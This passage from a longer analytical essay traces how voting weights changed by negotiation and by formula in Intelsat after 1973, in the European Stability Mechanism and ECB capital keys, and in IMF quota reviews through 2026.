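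The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) still needed ratification by two thirds of the interim members, which together had to hold at least two thirds of the quotas. English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, had argued before the first conference that the new terms could take effect without every old member if those left out received a fair financial settlement. The United States was the only government that could hold up the change by itself, because no other member had more than a third of the quotas.

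Unlike the interim agreement, the new one had a deadline with consequences. If it did not enter into force within eighteen months of 20 August 1971, the day it opened for signature, it could not do so at all, and the old weights would continue. Two thirds of the members had accepted it by December 1972. After a sixty-day waiting period, it took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the Maltese foreign ministry's copy of the treaty, eight days before the deadline.

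### The end of the American veto

Under the interim rules, a member's quota did not change when its traffic did, but the new agreement tied votes to use. From 1973, Intelsat recalculated each member's investment share every March from its use of the satellites over the previous six months. A paper in the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) had proposed periodic adjustments of this kind to stop the gap between ownership and use from widening.

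Members' votes on a new Board of Governors were set by these shares, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total. The Board divided any excess equally among the other governors. If one member accounted for half of all use, for example, it would have 40 per cent of the votes, and each of twenty other governors would gain half a percentage point.

Even with its votes capped at 40 per cent, the United States could have blocked any substantive decision if a two-thirds majority had been the only way to pass one. But a proposal also passed if all but three governors voted for it, regardless of how many votes those three had. The United States could therefore block a decision only if at least three other governors also withheld their support. The EU's governments later wrote a similar four-member condition into the Lisbon voting rule.

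| | Interim rules, 1964 | Interim rules with newcomers at their limit | Rules from 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US votes out of 100 | 61.0 | 50.6 | 40 at most |
| Could it carry an ordinary decision with its own votes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Votes it needed from others on major matters | 12.5 | 12.5 | At least 26.7 |
| Could it block a major decision alone? | Yes | Yes | No |

Every state also had one vote in a new Assembly of Parties, which decided questions of substance by a two-thirds majority. The governments and telephone companies that had invested in the system met in a third body, the Meeting of Signatories. Forethought describes its votes as weighted by use, but the agreement gave each signatory one vote there too.

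The Assembly could do little more than recommend general policy, while the Board bought the satellites and set the charges, so the United States had come close to getting the low-key assembly it wanted. Amendments were the exception. Once two thirds of the states voting in the Assembly had approved an amendment, ratification by 85 per cent of the member states was enough to bring it into force, whatever their investment shares, so the United States could no longer block one on its own. An amendment lapsed if too few states ratified it within eighteen months.

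### The handover from Comsat

Comsat had also managed the satellites for the other members since 1964, and several governments wanted an international staff to take over. Washburn remembered this as one of the hardest points to settle, because the other delegations wanted the new staff to take control sooner than the Americans wanted. The two sides compromised by agreeing on a timetable for the transfer.

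Comsat received a contract for technical and operational management that would end in February 1979, six years after the agreement entered into force. A secretary general took over the finances and much of the administration in the meantime. The Board had four years to study and recommend permanent arrangements, and the Assembly had to adopt a structure within five. A director general had to be in office by the end of 1976 and would supervise Comsat for its last two years. The definitive agreement therefore contained a sunset clause, with intermediate dates to make sure that a successor would be ready, and Comsat's term as manager ended in 1979 as planned.

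The director general had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, so Comsat could still get some of it, but the agreement allowed firms of any nationality to do the work. Shifflet's thesis suggests that Comsat looked for business outside Intelsat because it had lost its majority and its role as manager.

### The American share after 1973

By Washburn's account, Comsat still had more than half of the ownership and use during the negotiations. From 1973 it could cast no more than 40 per cent of the votes, and its investment share eventually fell far below that cap. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the share at 19 per cent in 1996, still the largest of any member. The formula could also raise a share. An undated Aviation Week news item, *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%*, reports an increase of about two percentage points in a year.

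The United States' share fell from 61 to 19 per cent partly because more than 100 countries had joined by 1977, and their traffic counted in full once the 17 per cent limit on newcomers was gone. Part of this decline would have happened under any rule that linked shares to use, but the interim rules would still have guaranteed the United States 50.6 per cent in 1996.

In 2001 the members turned Intelsat into a private company. ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remains, has 149 member states and monitors the company's public service obligations.

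The interim weights lasted eight and a half years, though the founders had planned for a little over five. When they ended, power shifted away from the United States by more than the 1964 treaty required. A new agreement that let every member discuss general policy and left the Americans with 51 per cent of the votes would have satisfied Article IX.

### Why the United States let its majority go

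Washburn's explanation was that Comsat's managers expected to lose the majority anyway, because they thought American use would grow more slowly than that of all other countries combined. But under the interim rules, the Americans would keep their majority however little they used the system, unless they agreed to link shares to use.

To keep more than half of the quotas, Comsat would have had to pay more than half of the agreed investment, financing more and more capacity for other countries' calls. This might still have been good business, because the consortium paid its members for the use of their capital. Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to Washburn to take the loss of control as a personal defeat.

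The duty to convene a conference by a set date explains why talks began in February 1969, but little else. The same article set a target date for finishing them, which the governments missed by three years without penalty. The duty did bring the Americans into a conference with all the members, instead of the small group they had chosen for the first negotiation. The eighteen-month limit on ratification seems to have had more effect, though it could be a coincidence that the governments met it so narrowly in 1973.

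Bargaining as a bloc helped the Europeans obtain the promise of a renegotiation in 1964, but it explains less about the years when the members had to keep that promise. West Germany worked with Canada and India, and the decisive package came from Japan and Australia, which the Americans had brought in to balance Europe. By then, the growth of the membership probably mattered more than European unity.

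Besides votes, European governments wanted the freedom to launch their own regional satellites. The Americans had entered the talks wanting a single system. Under the compromise, a member had to consult the Assembly about a separate international system, but the Assembly's finding was only a recommendation. A letter published by the U.S. State Department shows that the delegations disagreed over whether a proposal that failed to win two thirds counted as rejected, and that Washington had already given European ministers preliminary assurances about what it would do if that happened. Members that could build separate systems had less need to fight over every vote in Intelsat.

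The strongest reason the United States gave up its majority may be that it had already got most of what it wanted from it. It had wanted control over the choice of satellite and a quick success in space. It got the high-orbit type it preferred, which stays above one point on the equator and can serve cheap ground stations in poor countries. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. After that, the Board voted mostly on charges, budgets and contracts. These decisions affected money but not American security, since the armed forces had their own satellites and the agreement exempted national security systems.

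But a refusal would have offended the countries whose goodwill was a main purpose of the project, and any of them could leave on three months' notice. Comsat's interests also differed from the government's. The company held the votes and had seats on the US delegation, but the president appointed the delegation's head, and when its members could not agree, the State Department or the White House decided.

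## The ESM and the ECB: shares that change by formula

After 1973 Intelsat reset its members' votes every year according to their use of its satellites, without a new negotiation. Two institutions of the euro area, the EU countries that use the euro, also change shares by formula. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets the area's interest rates, and the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) is a rescue fund that lends to euro-area governments in severe financial difficulty.

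Governments signed the ESM's founding treaty in February 2012. Each member has one vote for each share it holds in the fund's capital, and each share has a face value of €100,000. Members agreed to pay in about a ninth of this capital at the outset and must provide the rest if the fund calls for it. A member with a larger share therefore has more votes, but it also pays in more and could lose more.

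### The twelve-year correction

A member's normal share in the ESM follows its country's share in the capital of the ECB, which depends half on population and half on gross domestic product (GDP). That formula is expensive for poor countries, because their populations are large relative to their economies. Article 42 of the ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026) therefore gives some new members a reduced share, which it calls a temporary correction. A country qualifies if its GDP per person was below 75 per cent of the EU average in the year before it joined. Its share is then:

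$$0.25 \times \text{share of ECB capital} + 0.75 \times \text{share of euro-area national income}$$

Population counts for about an eighth of the result instead of half. Bulgaria, the newest member, has subscribed €5.28 billion of capital under this formula, compared with the €8.68 billion it would have subscribed without the correction.

The correction lasts twelve years from the day the country adopted the euro. For countries that already had the euro in 2012, part of the period had passed before the ESM existed. When the period ends, the shares "shall be adjusted" under the treaty, so this is a sunset clause with the successor formula already in place.

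The Nice weights temporarily gave Poland extra votes, whereas the ESM's correction temporarily gives a poorer country fewer. When the correction ends, the country receives the missing votes and has to pay for them. It is therefore the only member with an obvious reason to prolong the correction, and the countries in this position are always small.

A country might be able to obstruct the change. The finance ministers on the ESM's Board of Governors must enter the new shares in an annex to the treaty by mutual agreement, so a single vote against would stop them. But a minister who refused would be breaching a clear duty, and the other members could take the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. A country that fails to pay for its shares also loses all its votes until it pays. So far, no correction has ended more than a few weeks late.

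| Member | Twelve years ended | New share took effect | Share before | Share after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | January 2019 | 19 February 2019 | 0.4247% | 0.4679% | 10% |
| Malta | January 2020 | 15 January 2020 | 0.0726% | 0.0899% | 24% |
| Slovakia | 1 January 2021 | 1 January 2021 | 0.8184% | 0.9849% | 20% |
| Estonia | 1 January 2023 | January 2023 | 0.1847% | 0.2541% | 38% |
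| Latvia | 1 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 | 0.2732% | 0.4001% | 46% |

The figures for Slovenia, Slovakia and Estonia come from notices that the ESM published as each correction ended, and Malta's new share comes from the ESM's *Amended Annexes I and II to the Treaty* (2020). Latvia's new share is in the ESM's *Amended Articles 8(1) and 8(2) of the Treaty* (2026), and its old one is the 19,353 shares it held earlier divided by the total at the time.

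Slovakia's case shows how an adjustment works. Until the end of 2020 it had 57,680 shares, and the full formula entitled it to 69,418. It acquired the missing 11,738 shares on 1 January 2021 and paid €134.15 million for them. The ESM passed the money to the members that gave up shares. Germany gave up 3,217 and received €36.77 million, France gave up 2,415 and received €27.6 million, and Italy gave up 2,122 and received €24.25 million. Slovenia, whose correction had ended two years earlier, gave up 56. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave up none, because their corrections were still running.

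Slovakia also became liable for a larger part of any future losses. Its total commitment to the fund rose by €1.17 billion, in return for 0.17 per cent of the votes.

For Latvia's adjustment, the ESM issued 9,029 new shares instead of transferring any from other members. The founding members' discounts had made the other founders' shares larger, but Latvia joined after the fund was set up, so its discount seems to have made the fund smaller instead. The other members therefore received no refund when Latvia paid its €103 million, though their percentage holdings still fell slightly.

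Three corrections are still running. According to the ESM, Lithuania's runs until the end of 2026 and Croatia's ends in 2034. Bulgaria's runs until the end of 2037, when Bulgaria will owe a further €388.7 million.

### The ECB's capital key

The national central banks of all EU countries own the ECB, and their percentage shares are called the capital key. The ECB recalculates the key every five years using population and GDP data from the European Commission, and whenever a central bank joins or leaves the system. The result binds the shareholders, whereas the World Bank's formula for its members' shares is only advisory. The ECB's *Capital subscription* (2026) lists nine changes since 1999, including one after the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020.

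The latest change took effect on 1 January 2024. It raised the shares of 17 central banks, lowered those of nine and left one the same, according to the ECB (2023). Italy's share fell the most, from 13.82 to 13.10 per cent. Germany's rose from 21.44 to 21.77 per cent, and Ireland's from 1.38 to 1.78 per cent. Italy lost 0.72 percentage points in one day, more than the 0.42 points that the five ESM members whose corrections have ended gained in total.

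These shares rarely count as votes, however. The ECB's main decision-making body is the Governing Council, which consists of the six members of the bank's Executive Board and the governors of the euro-area central banks. Article 10.3 of the European Union's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016) weights their votes by capital only for decisions under five articles, which cover:

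- the ECB's capital
- the key for subscribing to it
- the transfer of foreign reserves to the ECB
- the division among the central banks of the income they earn from monetary policy
- the division of the ECB's own profits and losses

The Executive Board has no votes on these matters, and the central banks of countries outside the euro do not take part. Among the euro-area central banks, Germany has 26.3 per cent of the capital, France 19.8 and Italy 15.8. Some of these decisions need two thirds of the capital and half of the shareholders, so no central bank can block such a decision alone. On interest rates, the governors of the Maltese and German central banks each have one vote in the months when they may vote.

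### Taking turns on the Governing Council

Every governor originally had a vote at every meeting. In March 2003, with ten countries about to join the EU, the heads of state or government changed this in a decision summarised in the European Parliament's *Central Bank, European System of Central Banks ESCB* (2003). Once there were more than 15 governors, they would take turns voting, with no more than 15 voting at any time. The governors of the five largest economies, ranked by GDP and the size of their banking sectors, would share four votes, and the rest would share eleven.

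The rotation was to start at a set number of members, not on a set date. Slovakia was due to become the sixteenth euro country on 1 January 2009, which would have started it. But the statute let the Governing Council postpone the start until there were more than 18 governors, if two thirds of all its members agreed. The Council did so on 18 December 2008.

The governors who took part in this decision were about to lose some of their votes, but they also had a technical reason. With 16 governors, the five in the first group would have shared four votes and each voted 80 per cent of the time, while the eleven in the second group would have shared eleven votes and voted every time. The statute did not allow governors from larger countries to vote less often than those from smaller ones. The Council could have given the first group a fifth vote, letting its governors vote every time too. The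 ECB's *Decision of the European Central Bank of 18 December 2008* (2009) rejects this as contrary to the intention that all governors take turns, and the alternatives as too complicated.

The arithmetic supports this reason. Governors in the second group would have voted 92 per cent of the time with 17 governors in total, and 85 per cent with 18. The system first worked as designed with 19, the latest start the statute permitted, when their figure fell to 79 per cent, just below the first group's 80.

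Estonia joined the euro in 2011 and Latvia in 2014. Lithuania became the nineteenth member on 1 January 2015, and the rotation began that day, six years after it could first have started. The ECB's *Rotation of voting rights in the Governing Council* (2014) explains that the Council had used its one postponement and that another would have violated the EU treaties. The governors could only delay the rotation up to a fixed limit, whereas the heads of government had been able to cancel the cut in the size of the European Commission.

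Baez Seara and Deyanova (2026) explain in *A new member at the table* that each of the five largest countries' governors now goes without a vote one month in five. Since Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, the other 16 governors have shared eleven votes, so under the statute five of them go without a vote each month. The blog post gives four, which was the figure before Bulgaria joined. If one more country adopted the euro, the 22 governors would be split into three groups. Those from the six smallest economies would share three votes, so each would vote half the time.

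The rotation has mainly strengthened the Executive Board, whose six members always vote. The Board had 6 of 24 votes (25 per cent) in December 2014 and 6 of 21 (29 per cent) the following month. If all 27 members of the Council voted today, the Board would have only 22 per cent, and the governors of the 16 smaller countries would have 59 per cent instead of the 52 per cent they have under the rotation. This shift is larger than any in the ESM, and it affects votes on interest rates. But the Council usually decides by consensus, and governors without a vote still attend and speak, so the rotation's practical effect is hard to measure.

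### Did the changes happen only because they were small?

A sceptic could say that governments let these formulas run because almost nothing depended on the result, and for the ESM's corrections this is largely true. The five changes together moved less than half a per cent of the votes, and none of the countries that gained could block anything by voting weight before or after. The ESM's loans normally need mutual agreement, so any member can veto one however few shares it has. Governments therefore risked very little by making the twelve-year rule automatic, and the fact that it has operated on time does not prove that a large country would give up something important on schedule.

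France did lose a veto in the ESM, though for another reason. Many decisions need 80 per cent of the votes cast, including the choice of the managing director, the fund's by-laws and most decisions of its Board of Directors, so a member with more than 20 per cent can block them alone. According to the ESM, France had 20.06 per cent until Bulgaria joined on 29 June 2026, and has had 19.91 per cent since.

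Bulgaria's arrival caused this, and the end of the corrections contributed little. If none of the five had ended, France would now have 19.99 per cent, still just too little for a veto. France could have blocked the change, because admitting a new member requires mutual agreement, but the governors approved Bulgaria's application in December 2025. The treaty's preamble states that every euro country will join the ESM, so refusing Bulgaria to protect a French veto would have been hard to defend.

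France lost little in practice. It can still block a loan, even under the emergency procedure, which requires 85 per cent of the votes cast instead of mutual agreement when delay would threaten the euro area. France also regains its old veto whenever enough small members miss a vote. If Croatia alone stayed away, France would have 20.01 per cent of the votes cast. The loss is therefore weak evidence that large members will give up real power to a formula, although it does show that a formula can remove a veto without a special negotiation.

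The ESM still uses the 2012 key, although the ECB updated its key in 2014, 2019 and 2024. This is better evidence against the sceptic. The ESM treaty allows the governors to adopt a newer key whenever a correction ends, a member joins or the authorised capital changes. They have had at least seven such opportunities since 2019, when five corrections ended and Croatia and Bulgaria joined. Germany still has 1.515 votes for every Italian vote, exactly as it did before Slovenia's correction ended, while the ratio in the ECB's current key is 1.66.

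| Member | Share of ESM votes, 2026 | Share of euro-area capital in the ECB, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| France | 19.9% | 19.8% |
| Italy | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Greece | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Ireland | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Adopting the current key would also be a modest change, and no member would lose a veto. Germany would still be the only member above 20 per cent, and Germany, France and Italy the only ones above 15. The governors have made every adjustment the treaty requires but have not adopted the current key, and small stakes alone do not explain that difference.

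An update would move more money than the other kind of adjustment, so the two are not perfectly comparable. Ireland would have to pay in roughly €500 million more, and Italy would get back about €1.3 billion. The decision needs mutual agreement, so Ireland could refuse because of the cost. Italy might also hesitate, despite the refund, because its voting share would be less than one percentage point above the 15 per cent it needs to block an emergency loan.

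## IMF quota reviews

Like the ESM's governors, IMF members keep old shares although newer calculations exist, but far more is at stake. IMF staff regularly recalculate each country's share under a 2008 formula, most recently with data through 2023 (IMF 2025). The results are not binding and now differ greatly from the shares members hold.

In 2008 the Executive Board, which runs the IMF's daily business, promised to recommend a realignment of quota shares in every general review, beginning with the fourteenth. Of the three reviews members have completed since then, the fourteenth realigned the shares, more than three years late, and the fifteenth and sixteenth left them unchanged.

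### What a quota decides

A member's quota determines how much it pays the IMF, most of its votes, and its share of any special drawing rights (SDRs) the IMF issues. SDRs are a reserve asset that members can exchange for hard currency. The quota also guides how much a member can borrow, normally up to twice its quota in a year and six times in total, as Tran (2024) explains in *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform*. The IMF keeps its accounts in SDRs, and each 100,000 SDRs of quota, about $134,000 in late 2023, carries one vote.

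The founders gave each member 250 basic votes, and in 1944 these made up 11.3 per cent of all votes. Quotas then grew so much that by 2008 basic votes were about 2 per cent of the total, according to *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University report by Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025). The 2008 reform replaced the fixed number with a fixed percentage, 5.502 per cent of all votes. Basic votes are now the only part of the IMF's voting weights that adjusts automatically. They change whenever quotas or the membership change, and according to the IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008), no organ of the Fund can interfere.

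Article III requires a general review of quotas at least every five years. The governors, usually finance ministers or heads of central banks, can change quotas only with 85 per cent of the total votes. The United States has 16.5 per cent, so the other members cannot change quotas without it. No other country could block a change alone, since Japan, in second place, has only 6.1 per cent. The euro-area countries and the United Kingdom have about a quarter of the votes between them and could block a change by voting together.

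The IMF also cannot reduce a member's quota without that member's consent. In practice, a country's share falls only when other countries' quotas grow faster. Members can therefore realign shares only when they increase total quotas, and a government that sees no need for more IMF funding has a legitimate reason to oppose realignment.

When a quota review adds money, members can divide it in three ways. An equal increase raises every quota by the same percentage, a selective increase follows the formula, and an ad hoc increase goes to particular countries on terms that members negotiate. According to Colodenco and colleagues, on average about 70 per cent of the new money in past reviews came as equal increases, so even a successful review tends to close only part of the gap.

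### The 2008 formula and its twenty-year terms

The formula combines four measures of a country's place in the world economy:

$$\text{calculated share} = (0.50\,Y + 0.30\,O + 0.15\,V + 0.05\,R)^{0.95}$$

Each letter stands for the country's percentage of a world total. $Y$ is GDP, measured 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. $O$ is openness, the sum of current payments to and receipts from other countries. $V$ is variability, a measure of how much those receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and $R$ is official reserves. The exponent, which the IMF calls a compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100. A country whose combined score is sixteen times another's has a calculated share about fourteen times as large.

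In Tran's figures from the 2021 update, the United States has about 21 per cent of world GDP on the blended measure, which contributes 0.50 × 21 = 10.5 points to its calculated quota share. It holds only 1.164 per cent of world reserves because it issues the main reserve currency, and these contribute 0.06 points. Openness and variability supply the rest, and the calculated share after compression is 14.9 per cent. The actual share is 17.4 per cent, 2.5 points more than the formula gives but still less than the US share of world output.

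China's 28 per cent of world reserves adds 1.4 percentage points to its calculated quota share. The same update put that share at 13.7 per cent, against an actual share of 6.4 per cent. Colodenco and colleagues found a wider gap using a later update, which put China's calculated share at 14.6 per cent. If the members applied the formula to every quota, the United States would have 13.99 per cent of the votes and lose its veto, while China would have 13.84 per cent, slightly too little to gain one.

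Two elements of the formula do have a time limit. In 2008 the directors disagreed about PPP, which raises the shares of emerging economies, and about the compression factor, and they settled the dispute by including both "for a period of 20 years", which ends in 2028. They would then review the scope for keeping the two elements, rather than drop them automatically, taking into account how far market and PPP figures had converged and whether all members had an adequate voice.

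The inclusion of PPP GDP falls between a sunset clause and a review clause. It has an end date, but the directors wrote no successor formula and did not settle what happens if their review ends in disagreement. By Tran's figures, emerging and developing economies have 42.7 per cent of world GDP at market rates and 58.9 per cent at PPP. Without PPP, their share on the blended measure would fall from about 49 to 42.7 per cent, lowering their calculated quota shares by roughly three percentage points before compression. But no member's votes would change in 2028 unless the members also agreed on a quota increase.

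### The 2010 reform

The members started the fourteenth review early and, according to an IMF staff paper, brought its deadline forward by two years, to January 2011. The financial crisis had left the Fund in need of money, which the large emerging economies could offer.

The governors approved the result on 15 December 2010. It would double total quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing emerging and developing economies. All Executive Board members would be elected, and advanced European countries would give up two of their seats. The governors aimed to bring these changes into force by the October 2012 annual meetings. They also promised a review of the formula by January 2013 and a fifteenth general review by January 2014, about two years early.

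The United States voted for the package and then took five years to ratify it. The quota increases needed consent from members holding 70 per cent of quotas, which the others could reach without the Americans. But the governors had made the increases conditional on the amendment about electing directors, and an amendment needs acceptance by members with 85 per cent of the votes, so Congress could in effect veto the whole package.

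In *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, Ranck and Smith of the Bretton Woods Committee attribute the reform's delay of three years and three months largely to the struggle between the US administration and Congress. Senators dropped the measure from an aid bill for Ukraine in March 2014, and Congress finally approved it in December 2015. According to the IMF, the amendment entered into force on 26 January 2016, and members could then pay for their quota increases.

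| Member | Quota share before January 2016 | Quota share after the reform | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.7% | 17.4% | −0.3 |
| Japan | 6.6% | 6.5% | −0.1 |
| China | 4.0% | 6.4% | +2.4 |
| Germany | 6.1% | 5.6% | −0.5 |
| France | 4.5% | 4.2% | −0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 4.5% | 4.2% | −0.3 |

China's share rose by three fifths, and China overtook Germany, France and the United Kingdom to become the third-largest member. The American share of votes fell from 16.7 to 16.5 per cent, well above the 15 per cent it needs for a veto. The United States had also protected its voting share in 2008, when it gave up only the part of its quota increase that it did not need to maintain that share.

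Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reform of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, judge that the relative allocation of quotas did not change significantly. This is fair for the United States but understates China's gain. Emerging and developing countries made a smaller net gain than the promised six points because some developing countries lost influence along with Western ones, as GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* points out. Nordquist and Christoph add that western European governments had not finished reducing their seats by 2024.

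The reform took almost no power from the United States, and its opponents in Congress objected more to the money and to the IMF's lending rules than to any loss of power. The countries waiting for more votes had no influence over that debate, and because the old shares stayed in place, they lost more than three years of the larger role they had been promised.

### A review that ended with nothing

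The Executive Board finished reviewing the formula on time, in January 2013, but did not agree on a new one. It reaffirmed the four principles behind the old one: a formula should be simple and transparent, suit the several purposes of quotas, produce broadly acceptable results and rest on good data. Members have been discussing the same improvements ever since. A note from the G20 presidency traces the case for dropping variability from the formula to the 2013 review. Critics consider variability a poor measure of how much a country might need to borrow, and including it mostly helps small and medium-sized advanced economies.

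The fifteenth review could not make much progress while the fourteenth still needed approval from Congress. The governors missed the January 2014 deadline and several later ones, and closed the review in February 2020 without increasing quotas. The US Treasury had argued that the IMF already had ample resources. Without an increase, the members had no means of realigning quotas.

The members instead agreed to double the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing credit line through which 40 members and central banks lend to the IMF. Lenders get no extra votes, so borrowing let the members strengthen the Fund without discussing who controls it. It also removed the financial pressure that had helped the emerging economies in 2010.

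The governors had complied with Article III, which required them only to conduct a review, but they had not kept the Executive Board's promise. The IMF (2008) had put that promise in a press release as a plain forecast that the Board would recommend further realignments every five years.

### An equal increase for everyone

The sixteenth review raised more money but did not realign members' shares. China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, told the IMF's steering committee in Marrakech in October 2023 that an increase should come with a new division of shares, according to Malay Mail's *PBoC governor* (2023), a Reuters report. The United States wanted members to add money at once and review the shares later. Instead of shifting votes, it proposed a third seat for sub-Saharan Africa on the Executive Board and a fifth deputy managing director to represent middle-income countries, as Malay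 Mail (2023) reported that September. The IMF added the African seat in November 2024.

Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, defended the plan as the only fair one available. She argued that without a new formula, any other division would mean "arbitrarily picking winners and losers" (quoted in DW, *Is the US denying China a bigger voice at the IMF?*). On 15 December 2023, the governors approved a 50 per cent quota increase for every member. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) reports that 92.86 per cent of the total votes were in favour, above the 85 per cent required. The members also agreed to cut the NAB, so that the Fund's lending capacity would stay about the same.

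Ethiopia is an example of why an increase of this kind does not change voting shares. Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November*, puts its quota at 300.7 million SDRs and its votes at 4,459. The quota accounts for 3,007 of these votes, and the other 1,452 are basic votes. After a 50 per cent increase, the quota would carry about 4,510 votes. Basic votes would also rise by half, to about 2,178, because they are a fixed percentage of the total. Ethiopia would then have about 6,690 votes out of 7.56 million, compared with 4,459 out of 5.04 million before, which is 0.09 per cent in both cases.

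The members could have divided the same money by the formula of 2008. Each country's new share would then have been an average, with two thirds of the weight on its old share and one third on its calculated share:

$$\text{new share} = \frac{100 \times \text{actual share} + 50 \times \text{calculated share}}{150}$$

The table applies this to the shares from Colodenco and colleagues. Their calculated shares include data that appeared after the vote, but the difference is small.

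| Member or group | Quota share in 2023 | After the equal increase | After an increase by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Euro area and United Kingdom | 26.5% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| Japan | 6.5% | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| China | 6.4% | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Other emerging and developing economies | 32.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (part of the row above) | 3.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

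With 16.5 per cent of quotas, the United States would have had about 15.7 per cent of the votes and kept its veto. Assuming calculated shares did not change, a second increase of the same size and kind would have left it with 15.1 per cent, and a third would have ended the veto. The veto was in no immediate danger in 2023, so protecting it cannot fully explain the American position. China's share would also have risen by 2.7 points in one review, which was probably unwelcome in itself.

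Colodenco and colleagues treat both concerns as fixed limits on what members can agree to. They define a politically feasible reform as one that preserves the blocking power of the United States and the Europeans and does not give China any. They quote Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr., a former IMF executive director from Brazil, who wrote that "veto power is used to protect veto power."

Yellen's argument also deserves some weight, because the formula would not have helped many of the countries that wanted reform. If the members applied it in full, only 41 of 153 emerging and developing economies would gain noticeably, and the group without China would lose a quarter of a percentage point. The poorest quarter of the membership would lose 0.6 points. An equal increase was the easiest solution to agree on, but the members could also have combined the formula with protection for poor countries, as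 they did in 2010, or agreed on ad hoc increases, as they did for China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey in 2006.

### From June 2025 to the Diriyah principles

In their decision, the governors asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches to a quota realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025. The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), the ministers who advise the governors, repeated that date in April 2024 (IMF 2024). The approaches were meant for the seventeenth review, which is due by December 2028 if the five-year period runs from the end of the sixteenth.

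The members abandoned this date two months before it arrived. In April 2025 the IMFC's chair, the Saudi finance minister Mohammed Aljadaan, issued the Diriyah Declaration, which called for progress in stages, starting with a set of general principles by April 2026. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a London group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, called the change both a delay and a downgrade.

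The developing countries accepted the new timetable. *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025), a statement by the G24, which coordinates their positions on monetary questions, notes the delay to the June task and supports the timetable. They had little choice, since they could not force the United States to discuss a formula, and a set of principles at least kept the subject open.

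The members met the new date. The Executive Board considered the text, the Diriyah Guiding Principles, on 6 April 2026, and the IMFC endorsed it on 17 April. The IMF (2026) published the eight principles in full. Under the fifth, formulas should continue to guide any change in quota shares, and changes should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, reduce "representation gaps" and protect the poorest members. Members should also make these changes regularly and on time, "while avoiding excessive change" in any one country's share, up or down, in a single review.

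The principles contain no date or formula and do not define "excessive". According to the preamble, the members have agreed to work on a new formula but disagree about whether the present one still meets the four principles of 2008. China's calculated quota share exceeds its actual share by 8.2 points. If the members limited China's gain in each review to the 2.4 points it gained in 2010, closing the gap would take four reviews, or about twenty years, provided China's economy grew no faster than the rest of the world's in the meantime.

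The limit also protects members from losing much at once. This may matter more to Japan and France than to the United States. The United States has a surplus of only 2.65 points over its calculated share, while Japan has a surplus of 2.13 points on a much smaller share, and France has 1.30.

In 2008 the Executive Board decided to recommend a realignment at every review. By 2023 this had become a promise of possible approaches by a fixed date, and by 2026 a set of principles to guide future discussions. The Bretton Woods Project (2023) observed that the commitments for the sixteenth review had existed in similar language for at least 15 years. The principles do give emerging economies something new to use, because members, including the United States, have now agreed in writing that representation gaps exist and that reviews should reduce them.

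### The deadline that keeps moving

Under the eighth principle, all members should carry out agreed reforms in a timely manner. When members endorsed the principle, the December 2023 quota increase still lacked enough consents to take effect, and the Bretton Woods Project (2026) pointed out that the United States had not ratified the increase.

No member's quota can rise until members with 85 per cent of all quotas have consented in writing, up from 70 per cent in 2010. The United States has 17.43 per cent, so it can hold up the increase even though no amendment is involved. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The increase needed another 12.22 points, but apart from the United States, the 58 countries that had not consented held only 9.79. A parallel condition requires lenders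 with 90 per cent of the NAB's credit line to accept the cut. By the same date, 38 of the 40 lenders, with 83.90 per cent, had accepted it, but the United States had not.

The original deadline for consent was 15 November 2024. The Executive Board has repeatedly moved it by six months:

| Decision to extend | New deadline |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | 15 May 2025 |
| 9 May 2025 | 15 November 2025 |
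| November 2025 | 15 May 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | 15 November 2026 |

The Executive Board needs only a majority of the votes cast to extend the deadline, so the deadline puts no pressure on members, unlike Intelsat's eighteen-month limit on ratification. Each extension also gives members more time to accept the 2010 quota increases, which two members had still not accepted fifteen years later.

The latest extension, set out in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026), expired on 15 November 2026. As of early December, the IMF does not seem to have announced what followed. A fifth extension is by far the most likely outcome, since the IMF took more than four months to publish its paper on the first extension, and the US Treasury was still seeking approval from Congress only a month before the deadline.

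The United States has delayed the increase even though the administration supports it and the American veto would remain intact. Ranck and Smith note that the president's 2026 budget request included the increase. They expect difficulty over accounting, because the Treasury treats a quota as an interest-bearing asset and the Congressional Budget Office assesses the cost differently. They also expect Congress to attach conditions, as it has done before.

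The IMF does not urgently need the money from the delayed quota increase. Most of the governments that lend to it directly have prolonged their loans until the increase takes effect, and the gaps left by the others had reduced its lending capacity by only about 2 per cent in October 2025. But the delay gives governments a reason to put off the next realignment, because the sixteenth review remains unfinished while the seventeenth is under way.

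### Resources first

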